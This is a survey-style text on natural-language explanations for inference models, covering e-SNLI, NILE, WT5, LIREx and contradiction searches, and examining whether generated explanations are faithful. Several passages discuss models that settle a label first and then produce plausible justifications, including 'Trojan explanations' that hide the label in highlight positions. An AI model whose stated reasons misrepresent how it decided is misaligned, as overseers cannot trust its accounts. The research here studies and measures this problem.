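The 2018 explain-then-predict system does not fit exactly into any of these categories. It resembles ST-RE, but its label network receives only the explanation. The ST-RE classifier also receives the sentence pair, so it could predict the label without using the explanation. In CAGE, BERT's predictions did depend on the explanations. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% BERT achieved without explanations.

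### Why word overlap is a poor score

Many of these papers scored explanations with BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases. The annotators' explanations scored low against each other (22.51), and e-InferSent's scored almost the same (22.40), so Camburu and colleagues judged BLEU unreliable for this task. When they graded explanations by hand, e-InferSent received only about a third of the possible credit.

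Camburu and colleagues point out that the sentence about the firemen is one word out of twenty away from being correct, and one wrong word lowers the overlap only slightly. But a correct explanation in different words gets a low score. This lowers the score for human annotators, who aren't trying to match each other's phrasing. A network trained on more than half a million e-SNLI explanations learns the most common phrases, which raises its score.

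BLEU ranked the three 2018 systems in the same order as hand grading, but it did not show how good any of them was, since both explanation-first systems outscored the human annotators. The largest version of WT5, with about 11 billion parameters, scored 33.7. Narang and colleagues thought it had picked up spurious characteristics of the reference explanations, not that it explained better than people do. On CoS-E, the explanations they wrote themselves scored only 0.51, partly because many of the references are nonsense. For a question whose answer is "cooties", the reference explanation is "american horror comedy film directed".

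Hase and colleagues' four designs all had BLEU scores between 19.41 and 20.94 on SNLI. BLEU did not correlate with LAS, their measure of how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output.

Asking people gives a better idea of whether an explanation makes sense. Narang and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 examples with their labels and explanations, and counted an explanation as good if most of its five raters said it supported the label. By this measure, 90% of WT5's explanations were good, compared with 78% of the human explanations in e-SNLI. A model can therefore write more convincing explanations than the people it learned from. As Narang and colleagues acknowledged, these ratings don't measure whether the explanations are faithful.

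### Training on explanations rarely improves the labels

Several groups hoped that explanations would make models more accurate. e-InferSent was no more accurate on SNLI than InferSent, so Camburu and colleagues tested whether its encoder, unchanged, could supply better sentence vectors for ten other tasks, such as classifying film reviews and recognising paraphrases. It did significantly better than InferSent on four tasks and worse on one. A control model trained to reproduce its input sentences instead of explaining them did better on two and worse on six, so the modest benefit came from the explanations and not merely from learning to write text.

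Without further training, e-InferSent scored barely higher than InferSent on other NLI datasets, with 57.16% against 57% on MultiNLI and 53.54% against 53.27% on the older SICK-E. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Its explanations got much worse on MultiNLI, where only 1.92% were correct among the correctly labelled pairs in the first 100. Raters accepted 82% of WT5's MultiNLI explanations, but WT5 had also trained on MultiNLI labels and the raters applied a looser standard.

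CAGE seemed to show a large gain from generated explanations. On the development set of CommonsenseQA, Rajani and colleagues reported 63.8% accuracy for BERT alone and 72.6% with explanations. The advantage disappeared on a later version with five answer choices instead of three, where CAGE got 55.7% and BERT alone 56.7%. Hase and colleagues could not reproduce the gain on the original version either. Their ST-RE model got 66.74%, compared with 68.84% for T5 without explanations. When they used GPT-2 and BERT, which are closer to the models in CAGE, accuracy was 63.16% with explanations and 67.89% without.

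None of the four designs changed accuracy significantly on SNLI. When Hase and colleagues trained the two multi-task designs on the full dataset, their accuracy was still within 0.2 points of plain T5's. The researchers suggest that models may learn how human explanations reveal the label while neglecting the rest of the content.

WT5 provides further evidence that learning to explain and learning to label are largely separate. Narang and colleagues kept all the e-SNLI labels but removed most of the explanations from the training data, and label accuracy stayed roughly constant. With only 100 explanations, the model still scored higher on BLEU than the best 2018 system. A hundred examples are probably enough to teach a large pre-trained model what an explanation should look like, but they would hardly change how it decides between entailment and contradiction.

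### Explanations as examples in a prompt

Since about 2022, researchers have often skipped the training and instead put a few worked examples in the prompt. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) tested both orders this way. In the explain-then-predict prompt, each example gives an explanation and then a label, and the model does the same for the new pair. The predict-then-explain prompt puts the label first, so the model's own explanation comes too late to affect its label. The explanations in the examples can still affect the label, because the model processes them before it predicts.

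The gains were small to moderate for OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and larger for text-davinci-002. On e-SNLI the models had plenty of room to improve. With examples but no explanations, their accuracy ranged from about 43% to 69%, while e-InferSent had reached 84% after training on the whole corpus.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested whether the source of the explanations matters. The study covered four models from 2024 and six datasets, including 168 pairs from e-SNLI. Each prompt contained six examples that the model had mislabelled when prompted without examples. The explanations came from e-SNLI's annotators, from the model under test, or from another language model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini). The annotators and models were all given the correct label. The table gives e-SNLI accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

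| Explanations in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 73.5 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| Human | 81.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 | 60.9 | 72.6 |
| Self-written | 82.6 | 78.9 | 63.9 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| By GPT-4o-mini | 80.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 53.5 | 70.1 |
| By o3-mini | 85.2 | 43.5 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 60.8 |

The examples themselves helped a good deal, since average accuracy without any was 59.3%, but adding explanations to them did not. Dhaini and colleagues report that explanations often raise accuracy on classification tasks, but on e-SNLI the best kind beat plain examples by only 0.2 points on average, far less than the variation between runs. Effects on individual models were sometimes large, in both directions. Human explanations raised Llama-70B's accuracy by about seven points and lowered Mistral's by the same amount, while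 explanations from o3-mini lowered Llama-70B's by thirty points.

The comparison between human and external explanations isn't quite fair. Dhaini and colleagues told the two external models not to reveal or hint at the label for e-SNLI, but not for any other dataset. Human e-SNLI explanations nearly always reveal the label. This difference may be why the external explanations did worse than human ones on e-SNLI but did well on most other datasets.

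Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether the content of the explanations matters by keeping the six example pairs and their labels but replacing each explanation with one from another e-SNLI pair. They used examples whose self-written explanations had scored high on an automated measure of faithfulness. Accuracy on e-SNLI fell by 5.3 points with self-written explanations, 10.6 with human ones (from 76.2% to about 65.6%), 16.2 with those from GPT-4o-mini and 12.8 with those from o3-mini. All four kinds of swapped explanation did worse than the same six examples without explanations, which gave 73.7%.

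The models' labels therefore depend on the content of the explanations in a prompt, not just on the presence of explanatory text. But these explanations are part of the input, so we can't tell from this test whether the explanation a model writes for a new pair describes how it chose the label.

Choosing more faithful examples did not reliably help either. Dhaini and colleagues ranked the self-written explanations by two automated faithfulness measures and built prompts from the top or the bottom of each ranking. Compared with a random choice, the top-ranked explanations raised average e-SNLI accuracy by 0.2 points under the first measure and 0.5 under the second. The bottom-ranked ones raised it by 2.4 points under the first measure and lowered it by 3.6 under the second. The two measures also gave different results on whether an explanation was faithful for 46% of the e-SNLI pairs.

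## NILE: one candidate explanation per label

In explain-then-predict, the second network predicts the label from the first network's explanation alone, so the explanation looks like the reason for the label. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argued in *NILE* that this is misleading. Their system writes an explanation for every possible label and then chooses among them.

### Why explaining first can still be post-hoc

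Kumar and Talukdar argue that the system resembles post-hoc generation. The first network trains on explanations of the correct label, so it must infer the label of a new pair before it can write an explanation. People also phrase e-SNLI explanations differently for each label ("Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs), so the second network can get the label from the phrasing alone. In that case the first network has determined the label, and the explanation is a justification produced along with it.

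In the stick example, a first network that chose contradiction because of "empty-handed" might generate the explanation that nobody can hold a stick and be empty-handed at the same time. The second network would recognise the pattern "nobody can … at the same time" and answer "contradiction", regardless of what the sentence was about.

An experiment by Wiegreffe and colleagues supports the claim that the first network determines the label. They trained T5 to generate explanations from sentence pairs without giving it any labels, then trained a classifier to predict the label from those explanations. The classifier was right on 89.11% of e-SNLI examples, only slightly below the 90.52% it reached with explanations from a T5 model also trained to predict labels. The gap was wider on the first version of CoS-E, where the accuracies were 53.47% and 62.00%. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that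 e-SNLI has so many training examples per label that a generator can learn which explanations go with each label.

The word "first" in the argument is questionable, though, because a language model writes from left to right and could determine the label partway through. The stick explanation doesn't reveal its label until the end, and a network might reach that label through the fact about hands. The argument works better for explanations that open with "Just because", because those two words reveal the label. Kumar and Talukdar also did not test whether the second network ignores content. Their evidence is an earlier finding that such systems generate explanations that contradict each other.

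They also made the practical complaint that neither of the older designs lets researchers test whether the stated reason mattered. In predict-then-explain, changing the explanation can't affect the label. In explain-then-predict, the second network receives only the explanation. If researchers swapped in a contradiction explanation from another pair, the network would still answer "contradiction", which would be correct whether it had used the explanation's content or only its phrasing.

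### Three generators and a selector

NILE stands for "Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations". Kumar and Talukdar divided the e-SNLI training data by label and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 medium (about 345 million parameters) on each part. They removed explanations that contained the whole premise or hypothesis, which left about 532,000 examples. Each training text consisted of the premise, the hypothesis, a marker and the human explanation, and the loss was computed only on the explanation.

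A generator trained only on entailment explanations will write one for any pair, whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis. In one SNLI pair, a child reaches up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is "A child is playing with a ball." The correct label is contradiction. The three generators wrote:

| Generator | Candidate explanation |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "A propeller is a type of ball." |
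| Contradiction | The child "cannot touch the propeller" while also playing with a ball (partly paraphrased) |
| Neutral | Touching the propeller does not mean that the child is playing with a ball (paraphrased) |

A second component, which Kumar and Talukdar call the Explanation Processor, then scores each label. It is in effect a *selector*, built by fine-tuning a RoBERTa model with about 125 million parameters. NILE outputs the highest-scoring label and presents that label's candidate as the explanation.

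Every pair now comes with one candidate in each of the three forms, so the form no longer reveals the label. The selector has to use some other difference between the candidates, and the obvious one in this example is that a propeller is not a type of ball.

### Three ways to score the candidates

Kumar and Talukdar first describe a version called NILE-PH, in which the selector receives the candidates without the premise and hypothesis. RoBERTa turns a text *t* into a vector

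F(t) = tanh(W · c),

where c is RoBERTa's output for the first token and W is a learned matrix. The selector computes the scores from such vectors in one of three ways.

The *Independent* rule scores each candidate separately. If t_x is the candidate for label x, its score is

ℓ_x = w · F(t_x),

with the same learned weights w for all three labels. Kumar and Talukdar expected this score to represent how true the candidate is. That would rule out the propeller sentence, but truth is not always enough. In another pair, the premise has two women embracing and the hypothesis has sisters hugging goodbye, and the correct label is neutral. The entailment generator wrote "Sisters are women." This is true, but it would only help if the premise had mentioned sisters and the hypothesis women. A selector without access to the pair can't know which way round they were.

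The *Aggregate* rule also uses a bad candidate as evidence for another label. If the best that the entailment generator can come up with is "A dog is a cat", the pair is probably a contradiction. The selector therefore computes two numbers for each candidate, V₁ for evidence in favour of its claim and V₂ for evidence against it, and combines them:

ℓ_entailment = log( exp V₁(t_entailment) + exp V₂(t_contradiction) )

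ℓ_contradiction = log( exp V₁(t_contradiction) + exp V₂(t_entailment) )

ℓ_neutral = V₁(t_neutral)

The log-sum-exp function gives a result slightly above the larger of its two inputs, so strong evidence from either source is enough. Neutral has only one term because evidence against it doesn't indicate which of the other two labels is right.

Invented numbers for the propeller pair show the difference. Suppose V₁ is −2 for the entailment candidate, 1 for the contradiction candidate and 2 for the neutral one. With these scores alone, neutral would win because its candidate sounds reasonable. Now suppose V₂ is 3 for the entailment candidate, since its claim is plainly false, and −1 for the contradiction candidate. The Aggregate scores are then about −0.7 for entailment, 3.1 for contradiction and 2 for neutral, so the system correctly predicts contradiction.

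The *Append* rule joins the three candidates into one text, each after the name of its label, and computes

ℓ_x = w_x · F(joined text),

with separate weights for each label. The selector can then compare the candidates in any way it learns to.

### A shortcut, and training against it

In the full system, the selector also receives the premise and hypothesis. Under the Append rule, it could then ignore the candidates and predict the label from the premise and hypothesis alone. The other two rules prevent this by applying one scoring function to three inputs that differ only in the candidate. A selector that ignored the candidates could not distinguish the labels, and under the Independent rule it would give all three the same score.

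However, the selector can also bypass the explanations in a less obvious way. When it scores the contradiction candidate for the propeller pair, it can identify the candidate as a contradiction explanation from the wording "cannot … while". It then only has to check whether the two sentences contradict each other, which it can do without using the candidate's claim about propellers. This gives high accuracy, even though the selector uses the explanation only to identify the label it supports.

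To fix this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples with mismatched explanations. For a contradiction pair, they drew contradiction explanations at random from other pairs and trained the selector to score the pair's own explanation higher. The propeller pair, for example, might be given "competing and catching are different actions", which the contradiction generator wrote for a pair about cyclists and fishing. This explanation and the propeller pair's own both have the form of a contradiction explanation, so the selector has to use some of the content to tell them apart.

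Kumar and Talukdar use the name NILE only for systems with this extra training, which they applied to the Independent and Aggregate rules. They call the versions without it NILE-NS.

### Accuracy and human ratings

The NILE paper compares its system with a version of explain-then-predict rebuilt with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and with a post-hoc baseline. In the latter, RoBERTa predicts the label from the pair, and the system then prints the candidate explanation for that label from NILE's generators. All systems were trained on SNLI and tested on SNLI and, without further training, on MultiNLI. Annotators who were not NLP specialists judged the explanations for the first 100 pairs of each evaluation set (five annotators for SNLI and three for MultiNLI). The table gives the average number of explanations the annotators accepted among those with a correct label.

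| System | SNLI test accuracy | Correct explanations, SNLI | MultiNLI accuracy (matched) | Correct explanations, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-then-predict, rebuilt | 86.22% | 71.2 | 56.11% | 22.7 |
| Post-hoc baseline | 91.49% | 81.4 | 79.29% | 47.7 |
| NILE-PH, Independent | 84.13% | 72.0 | 54.95% | 34.3 |
| NILE-PH, Aggregate | 85.29% | 73.4 | 56.45% | 34.7 |
| NILE-PH, Append | 88.11% | 78.0 | 61.33% | 43.3 |
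| NILE-NS, Independent | 90.91% | 80.8 | 74.84% | 49.7 |
| NILE-NS, Aggregate | 91.08% | 80.6 | 75.73% | 49.3 |
| NILE-NS, Append | 91.12% | 80.4 | 77.07% | 52.3 |
| NILE, Independent | 90.73% | 82.4 | 72.91% | 45.7 |
| NILE, Aggregate | 90.91% | 81.4 | 72.94% | 45.7 |

On SNLI, NILE's accuracy is less than one percentage point below the post-hoc baseline's. Over five training runs, validation accuracy averaged 91.77% (standard deviation 0.06) for the baseline and 91.09% (standard deviation 0.19) for NILE with the Independent rule, so the gap is probably real.

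The explanation counts are harder to interpret because they rise with the number of correct labels. NILE got 90 or 91 of the 100 SNLI labels right, while the rebuilt explain-then-predict model got only 77. Among correctly labelled pairs, explain-then-predict had the highest share of accepted explanations, at 92.5% against about 90.5% for NILE. Hase and colleagues describe the ratings as a test of whether people can recover the correct label from an explanation, which does not measure how the model arrived at its own label.

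NILE and the post-hoc baseline also use the same generators, so they output the same explanation whenever they choose the same label. If that explanation is faithful in only one of the systems, a reader can't tell from the text.

NILE's margin over explain-then-predict is much larger on MultiNLI, and it extends to explanations as well as labels. Raters accepted 47% of explain-then-predict's explanations for correctly labelled pairs, compared with 71% to 72% of NILE's. Kumar and Talukdar take this as evidence that NILE is a more general framework. But the post-hoc baseline reached 69% and had more correct explanations overall than NILE, so most of the improvement must come from having a separate generator for each label. NILE's labels were less accurate on the new genres, at about 73%, which is six points below the baseline. The extra training accounts for two or three of those points.

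The generators also produced weak explanations. In one MultiNLI pair, a man named Severn tells someone that they and their friends are not welcome, and the hypothesis is that he said the people were not welcome there. The entailment generator's output was "Friends are people", and the contradiction generator's was "People who are not welcome here are not welcome here."

NILE-PH is the least accurate version of NILE, but Kumar and Talukdar say it fits their original aims more naturally than NILE does. Its selector has no access to the pair, and the form of the candidates doesn't reveal the label, so its 84% to 88% accuracy on SNLI must come from their content. This is a better reason to think that explanations can determine a label than anything in explain-then-predict, where form and content always indicate the same label. It doesn't prove that the selector uses the reasons in the explanations,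 because a generator that has only seen entailment pairs may write clumsily when given a contradiction, and the selector could learn to spot clumsy text. Kumar and Talukdar did not run their faithfulness tests on NILE-PH.

### Erasing and shuffling the explanations

They tested the other versions in two ways. First, they removed either the explanations or the sentence pair from the input. This test, called erasure, applies the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests for highlights to whole explanations. Second, they shuffled the explanations within each label, so every pair still had an entailment, a contradiction and a neutral candidate, but the candidates came from other pairs. All figures are for the SNLI validation set.

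| System | Full input | Pair only | Explanations only | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE-NS, Independent | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| NILE-NS, Aggregate | 91.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| NILE-NS, Append | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| NILE, Independent | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |
| NILE, Aggregate | 91.2% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 31.6% |

The 33.8% in the pair-only column is about what a system would score by giving every pair the same label. This follows from the scoring rules, because without candidates the Independent scores are equal, and under the Aggregate rule entailment and contradiction tie ahead of neutral. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the design guarantees comprehensiveness here, so these drops are not evidence of anything the selector learned. The Append row is more informative because the selector lost half a point without explanations,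 which shows that it hardly relied on them.

With the explanations alone, NILE-NS did much better than NILE. By the usual reading of erasure scores, that makes NILE-NS the more faithful system.

Shuffling the explanations reversed the ranking. NILE fell to chance, while NILE-NS with the Independent rule lost only 3.5 points, even though every explanation was about some other scene. In effect, NILE-NS would label the propeller pair a contradiction and give as its reason that competing and catching are different actions. Such a small loss is expected if the model uses the shortcut, because shuffling within a label preserves the explanations' form but destroys their connection to the pair.

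Kumar and Talukdar conclude that general-purpose erasure scores are not enough and that researchers need probes designed for the task. The case for this is strong, because someone who had run only the erasure test would have picked NILE-NS, which barely uses what its explanations say. NILE-NS has a high sufficiency score because its selector can get a good deal out of the explanations when it has nothing else, but it makes little use of them when it also has the premise-hypothesis pair.

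### What the shuffling test leaves open

The test gives weaker support to the claim in the paper's title, that NILE's explanations are faithful. Kumar and Talukdar had trained the selector to give mismatched explanations low scores and then tested it on mismatched explanations. When all three candidates came from other pairs, they resembled the examples the selector had been trained to score low, and its choice among them was close to arbitrary. The fall to 35.3% confirms that the training worked, but passing a test the selector hadn't been trained for would have been more surprising.

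A selector could also produce every number in NILE's rows without using the reasons in the explanations. For each candidate, it would need to check whether the pair has the relation that the candidate's form suggests and whether the candidate is about the same things as the pair. For the propeller pair, only the contradiction candidate passes both checks. After shuffling, every candidate fails the second check and accuracy drops to chance. Without the pair, neither check is possible, and without the candidates, the selector has nothing to tell the labels apart. Such a selector decides the relation from the premise and hypothesis and then picks a candidate with matching vocabulary.

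Replacing a candidate explanation with a bad reason on the same topic would help show whether NILE responds to the quality of the reason. For example, the contradiction candidate could be replaced with "A child cannot stand on grass while playing with a ball", which has the right form and mentions the right scene but is false. If NILE still chose contradiction with a similar score, the quality of the reason would not have mattered. Kumar and Talukdar report no such test. The accuracy figures do suggest that the selector relies heavily on the premise and hypothesis, since giving it access to them raised SNLI accuracy by about six points over the explanation-only versions with the same rules.

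Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, raised a similar objection to highlights. They discuss systems in which one component highlights some words and another predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers had accepted this arrangement as faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the first component can choose a label by itself and then highlight whatever words will lead the second to the same label. They imagine a reviewer who is "disappointed" that a film about Iran is so short. The first component might judge the review negative because of the word "Iran" but highlight "disappointed". The reader would then see a sensible highlight that played no part in the judgement.

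They also describe *Trojan explanations*, which carry the label in a way that readers won't notice, for instance in the positions of the highlighted words. To test whether this could happen, they trained a classifier to predict a model's decisions from those positions alone. On a set of film reviews, it matched 69.11% of one model's decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the positions carried information about the decisions, but doesn't prove that the model used it. The stock phrases in e-SNLI explanations can carry the label in a similar way, although readers who look for them can see them.

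The Aggregate rule makes good use of the evidence, but NILE can then print an explanation that had little effect on the decision. With the invented numbers for the propeller pair, contradiction won because the entailment candidate was obviously false. NILE would still print the contradiction candidate, about touching a propeller while playing with a ball, although it contributed little to the score. A faithful explanation would have been that the best available argument for entailment was absurd.

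Even if the selector weighed the reasons properly, we still wouldn't know why the generators produced them. For example, GPT-2 wrote that a propeller is a type of ball, and the sentence doesn't show what in the premise or hypothesis led to it. The selector also can't choose a good reason that no generator produced.

Kumar and Talukdar concede that NILE behaves as expected under shuffling because they designed it to, that the extra training may have taught it other biases, and that finding and fixing those is future work. They argue that NILE makes such problems testable, because a researcher who suspects a shortcut can edit the candidates, see whether the label changes, and add training examples if the suspicion proves right. They define faithfulness as how well explanations correlate with the model's decision-making, and they measure it by how sensitive the decision is to the explanation.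 NILE passed one test by that standard, but the shuffling test does not show whether the printed explanation describes what influenced the choice of label.

### Later systems that choose among explanations

Hase and colleagues' ST-RA design also generates an explanation for each label, but the explanations are less necessary to its classifier. In NILE's Independent selector, the candidate explanation is the only input that indicates which label is being scored. The ST-RA classifier computes the probability of a named label given the sentence pair and that label's explanation, so it can distinguish the labels without using the explanation.

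Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, tried to fix NILE's false candidates, such as the claim about propellers, which they attributed to telling the generator which label to defend. In their system, one model marks the words in the hypothesis that seem relevant to each label, and a single GPT-2 model writes an explanation from each set of marked words without being given the label. For a pair about families queuing for a ride and people waiting to see a movie, the words marked for entailment led to "People waiting in line are not waiting to see a movie," a reasonable explanation that argues for contradiction instead.

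To choose among the three explanations, Zhao and Vydiswaran trained an ordinary NLI classifier on the premise and hypothesis. The explanation for the label this classifier predicts is passed, along with the pair, to a final model, which predicts the label and is trained to reproduce the classifier's probabilities. LIREx therefore explicitly selects an explanation to match a label already chosen from the pair, which NILE's selector may do implicitly.

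It was slightly more accurate than NILE. It scored 91.87% on the SNLI test set, against 91.55% for the same model without explanations, and 79.85% on MultiNLI, against 80.12%. Zhao and Vydiswaran call the explanations faithful because removing them lowered accuracy on the SNLI validation set from 92.22% to 90.95%. A drop of 1.27 points suggests that the explanations did not change the label for most pairs.

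The LIREx paper also tests a version of its model on NILE's candidates, replacing the chosen candidate at test time with one of the three at random. Validation accuracy fell from 91.59% to 85.97%, which the paper attributes to NILE's false explanations. But the model still relied mostly on the premise and hypothesis. About two-thirds of the random candidates supported a wrong label, so the accuracy of a model that followed its explanation would have dropped towards one-third.

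Zhao and Vydiswaran had annotators check whether explanations contained the important words, and LIREx scored 97 to 99 out of 100, while NILE scored 84. The comparison favours LIREx because the annotators checked its explanations against the words that LIREx had marked and used to generate them, but checked NILE's against words that people had highlighted.

Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to multiple-choice questions in *PINTO*. They credit Kumar and Talukdar with the point that a generator that writes only one explanation has to make an "early decision", which the next model can do little more than recover. In PINTO, a language model with 20 billion parameters receives seven worked examples and writes an explanation for every answer choice. A much smaller model then scores each choice by the average log-probability of its words, given the question, the choices and the explanation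 for that choice.

The smaller model could ignore the explanations, as in ST-RA, so Wang and colleagues trained it to be less confident when they tampered with them. In some training steps they hid the explanation, and in others they replaced part of it with random words. For those inputs they softened the target, from full probability on the correct answer to

Q′ = (1 − ε) · Q + ε · U,

where Q puts all the probability on the correct answer, U is usually spread evenly over the choices, and ε is between 0 and 1. The aim is the same as that of NILE's mismatched examples, but the damage is cruder. A model can notice random words in a sentence without following the argument, whereas NILE's mismatched explanations are at least normal sentences. Wang and colleagues report better accuracy on four question-answering datasets and explanations that are more faithful than those of competing systems,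 as judged by how much they help another model predict PINTO's answers.

Other successors were less concerned with faithfulness. *FLamE* (2023) used GPT-3 to write the explanations and fine-tuned a smaller model on them, and it reports an accuracy gain of 5.7% over GPT-3 Davinci on inference tasks. According to *Explanation-aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-context Learning* (2023), FLamE considers the explanations written for each label and picks the label with the highest score overall, so it can pick a label because of an explanation written for a different one.

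*EVADE* (2025) aims to find annotation errors in NLI data, not to predict labels. It prompts a language model for every distinct explanation of why a given label holds, but allows the model to write none if it judges the label to be wrong, an option NILE's generators didn't have. A second step checks the explanations. A generator that can decline doesn't have to argue that a propeller is a ball, but it has to judge the label before it writes anything, so part of the decision moves back into a model that nobody can inspect.

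*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a scoring step that is easier to inspect. As under NILE's Independent rule, each competing answer has its own explanation, and the answer with the best-scoring explanation is chosen. The scorer is a linear regression over a few named features instead of a neural network, so readers can see how much each feature counts. One feature measures how certain the wording is, on the hypothesis that a language model hedges more when it explains the weaker answer. If that is right, the wording of an explanation indicates which answer the model already favours, even when the explanation supports the other one.

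## Explanations that contradict each other or do not follow

Kumar and Talukdar could shuffle NILE's explanations because its selector takes them as input. With most systems, researchers have only the output labels and explanations, but they can still check whether a model's explanations contradict each other and whether an explanation would justify its label if true.

### Searching for contradictions

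Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for contradictions in the output of the explain-then-predict system with attention. They kept each premise fixed and changed only the hypothesis, because two explanations may clash only when they describe the same scene. To find suitable hypotheses, they worked backwards from the explanation they wanted:

1. Train a reverse model that receives a premise and an explanation and writes the hypothesis.
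2. Take one of the system's explanations and list sentences that contradict it.
3. Give each listed sentence to the reverse model, along with the premise, to get a new hypothesis.
4. Run the original system on the premise and the new hypothesis. If its explanation exactly matches a sentence on the list, record the two explanations as inconsistent.

They built the list in two ways. The first was to delete a "not" or "n't" from an explanation. They never added a negation, because that could have made the sentence ungrammatical. The second was to take the terms from an explanation that fit one e-SNLI template and put them into a template for a different label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" fits a contradiction template, and putting "eat" and "sleep" into the entailment template "X implies Y" gives "Eat implies sleep." Only 2.6% of the test explanations had neither a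 negation nor a matching template.

In one pair, the premise is "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis is "A guy is outside in the snow." The system labelled the pair entailment and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." This explanation fits the entailment template "X is Y", and switching to the contradiction template "X is not Y" gives "Snowboarding is not done outside." The reverse model received the premise and the negated sentence, and generated the hypothesis "The guy is outside." The original system then labelled the new pair a contradiction and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside." The two labels are inconsistent because the new hypothesis claims less than the old one, so a premise that entails the old one must also entail the new one.

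The search produced 1,044 inconsistencies from 9,824 test pairs. Many repeated the same two explanations with different hypotheses, leaving 540 distinct pairs of explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82%. Most of the unrealistic hypotheses repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Applying the 82% rate to all 540 gives about 443, or 4.51% of the number of test pairs.

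The true number could be higher, because the search required an exact match and would have missed "Snowboarding is an indoor sport." But some of the recorded pairs may not be contradictions. The template rule treats neutral and contradiction explanations as incompatible, although "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" and "The man is not a prisoner" can both be true. Camburu and colleagues report a manual check of the hypotheses but not of the contradictions.

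They also looked for inconsistencies by reading explanations, and found none in the first 50 test examples or among the 16 explanations that mention snowboarding. The system also gave sensible answers when they swapped "bird" and "swan" between premise and hypothesis ("Not all birds are a swan" in one direction, "A swan is a bird" in the other). The 4.51% is therefore the success rate of a deliberate search, and someone using the system normally would probably see contradictions much less often.

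### Unfaithful explanation or faulty decision

Camburu and colleagues conclude that when two explanations contradict each other, either an explanation does not describe how the model decided, or the model decided badly, or both. The search does not show which of these happened.

They illustrate this with a system that answers questions about pictures. Asked whether a picture contains an animal, it says yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether the same picture contains a husky, it says no, because there is no dog. The system may have detected the dog when answering the first question but missed it when answering the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in how the system processes images. Or it may have detected the dog both times and rejected "husky" for some other reason, in which case the second explanation would be unfaithful.

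In the snowboarding case, the label network receives only the explanation, so "Snowboarding is not done outside" produced the wrong label. But we don't know why the first network generated that explanation. That network may have treated snowboarding as an indoor activity for this pair, in which case the explanation reflects a real mistake. Or it may have determined the label first and then filled in a stock phrase, as Kumar and Talukdar suspected of such systems.

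Consistent explanations aren't necessarily faithful. A system could choose its labels from cue words in the hypothesis and copy its explanations from a fixed list of true facts. Its explanations would never contradict each other or mention the cue words that determined the labels.

### A faster search and a partial repair

Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, ran the 2019 search on a version of WT5 with 220 million parameters. That search generated 24 million candidate sentences, took ten days, and found an inconsistency for 2.19% of the e-SNLI test pairs. Their own search used about 88,000 candidates, took 40 minutes, and found an inconsistency for 12.88% of the pairs.

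The new search replaces the templates with three general rules: add or remove a negation, replace an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replace the last noun with an unrelated one. The opposites and unrelated nouns come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that links pairs of terms by relations. Some entries are wrong (one lists "man" as the opposite of "person"), so Jang and colleagues checked 3,000 of the inconsistencies they had detected and blocked the few entries that caused false detections.

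They then tried to make the models more consistent by adding facts to the input. Their method, KNOW, retrieves the highest-scoring ConceptNet entry for each thing mentioned in the premise, turns it into a sentence and appends it to the pair. The table gives the percentage of test items for which the new search found at least one inconsistency. CoS-E is the set of multiple-choice questions with explanations that Rajani and colleagues used for CAGE.

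| System | Dataset | Original model | With added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5-base | e-SNLI | 12.88% | 11.45% |
| CAGE | CoS-E | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| WT5-base | CoS-E | 0.95% | 0.84% |

Models with better-rated explanations did not always produce fewer contradictions. On CoS-E, raters preferred WT5's explanations to CAGE's, but the search for contradictions succeeded more than twice as often against WT5. On e-SNLI, NILE had better ratings than WT5, and the search succeeded less often against it. However, NILE produced a larger share of the contradictions that the search proposed (2.27%, against 1.70% for WT5), so its lower rate may only reflect that the rewriting rules fitted fewer of its explanations.

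NILE's design makes its inconsistencies easy to understand. For a premise about a dog standing near snow and looking at water, it rejected the hypothesis "A bird is standing near snow" because "A dog is not a bird," but accepted "A bird is near water" because "A dog is a bird." The entailment generator produced the second explanation, a false candidate like the claim that a propeller is a ball, but this time the selector chose it.

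The added facts helped in some cases. WT5 had explained one label by saying that a dirt bike is a motorbike and another by saying that it is not. When its input included the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, it gave the first explanation both times. On e-SNLI, the inconsistency rate fell by 23% for NILE and 11% for WT5, though Jang and colleagues do not mark the WT5 drop as statistically significant. They also report that the method removed 58% of the successful attacks and that about 20% of the inconsistencies in the modified models were new, which together suggest a larger drop of about half.

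Some of the remaining inconsistencies are also doubtful. One example pairs "Some dogs implies multiple dogs" with "Some dogs implies not many dogs", but three dogs are multiple dogs and not many. Even fixing every inconsistency would not make the explanations faithful. If the input includes the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, a model can copy this into its explanation without using it to choose the label.

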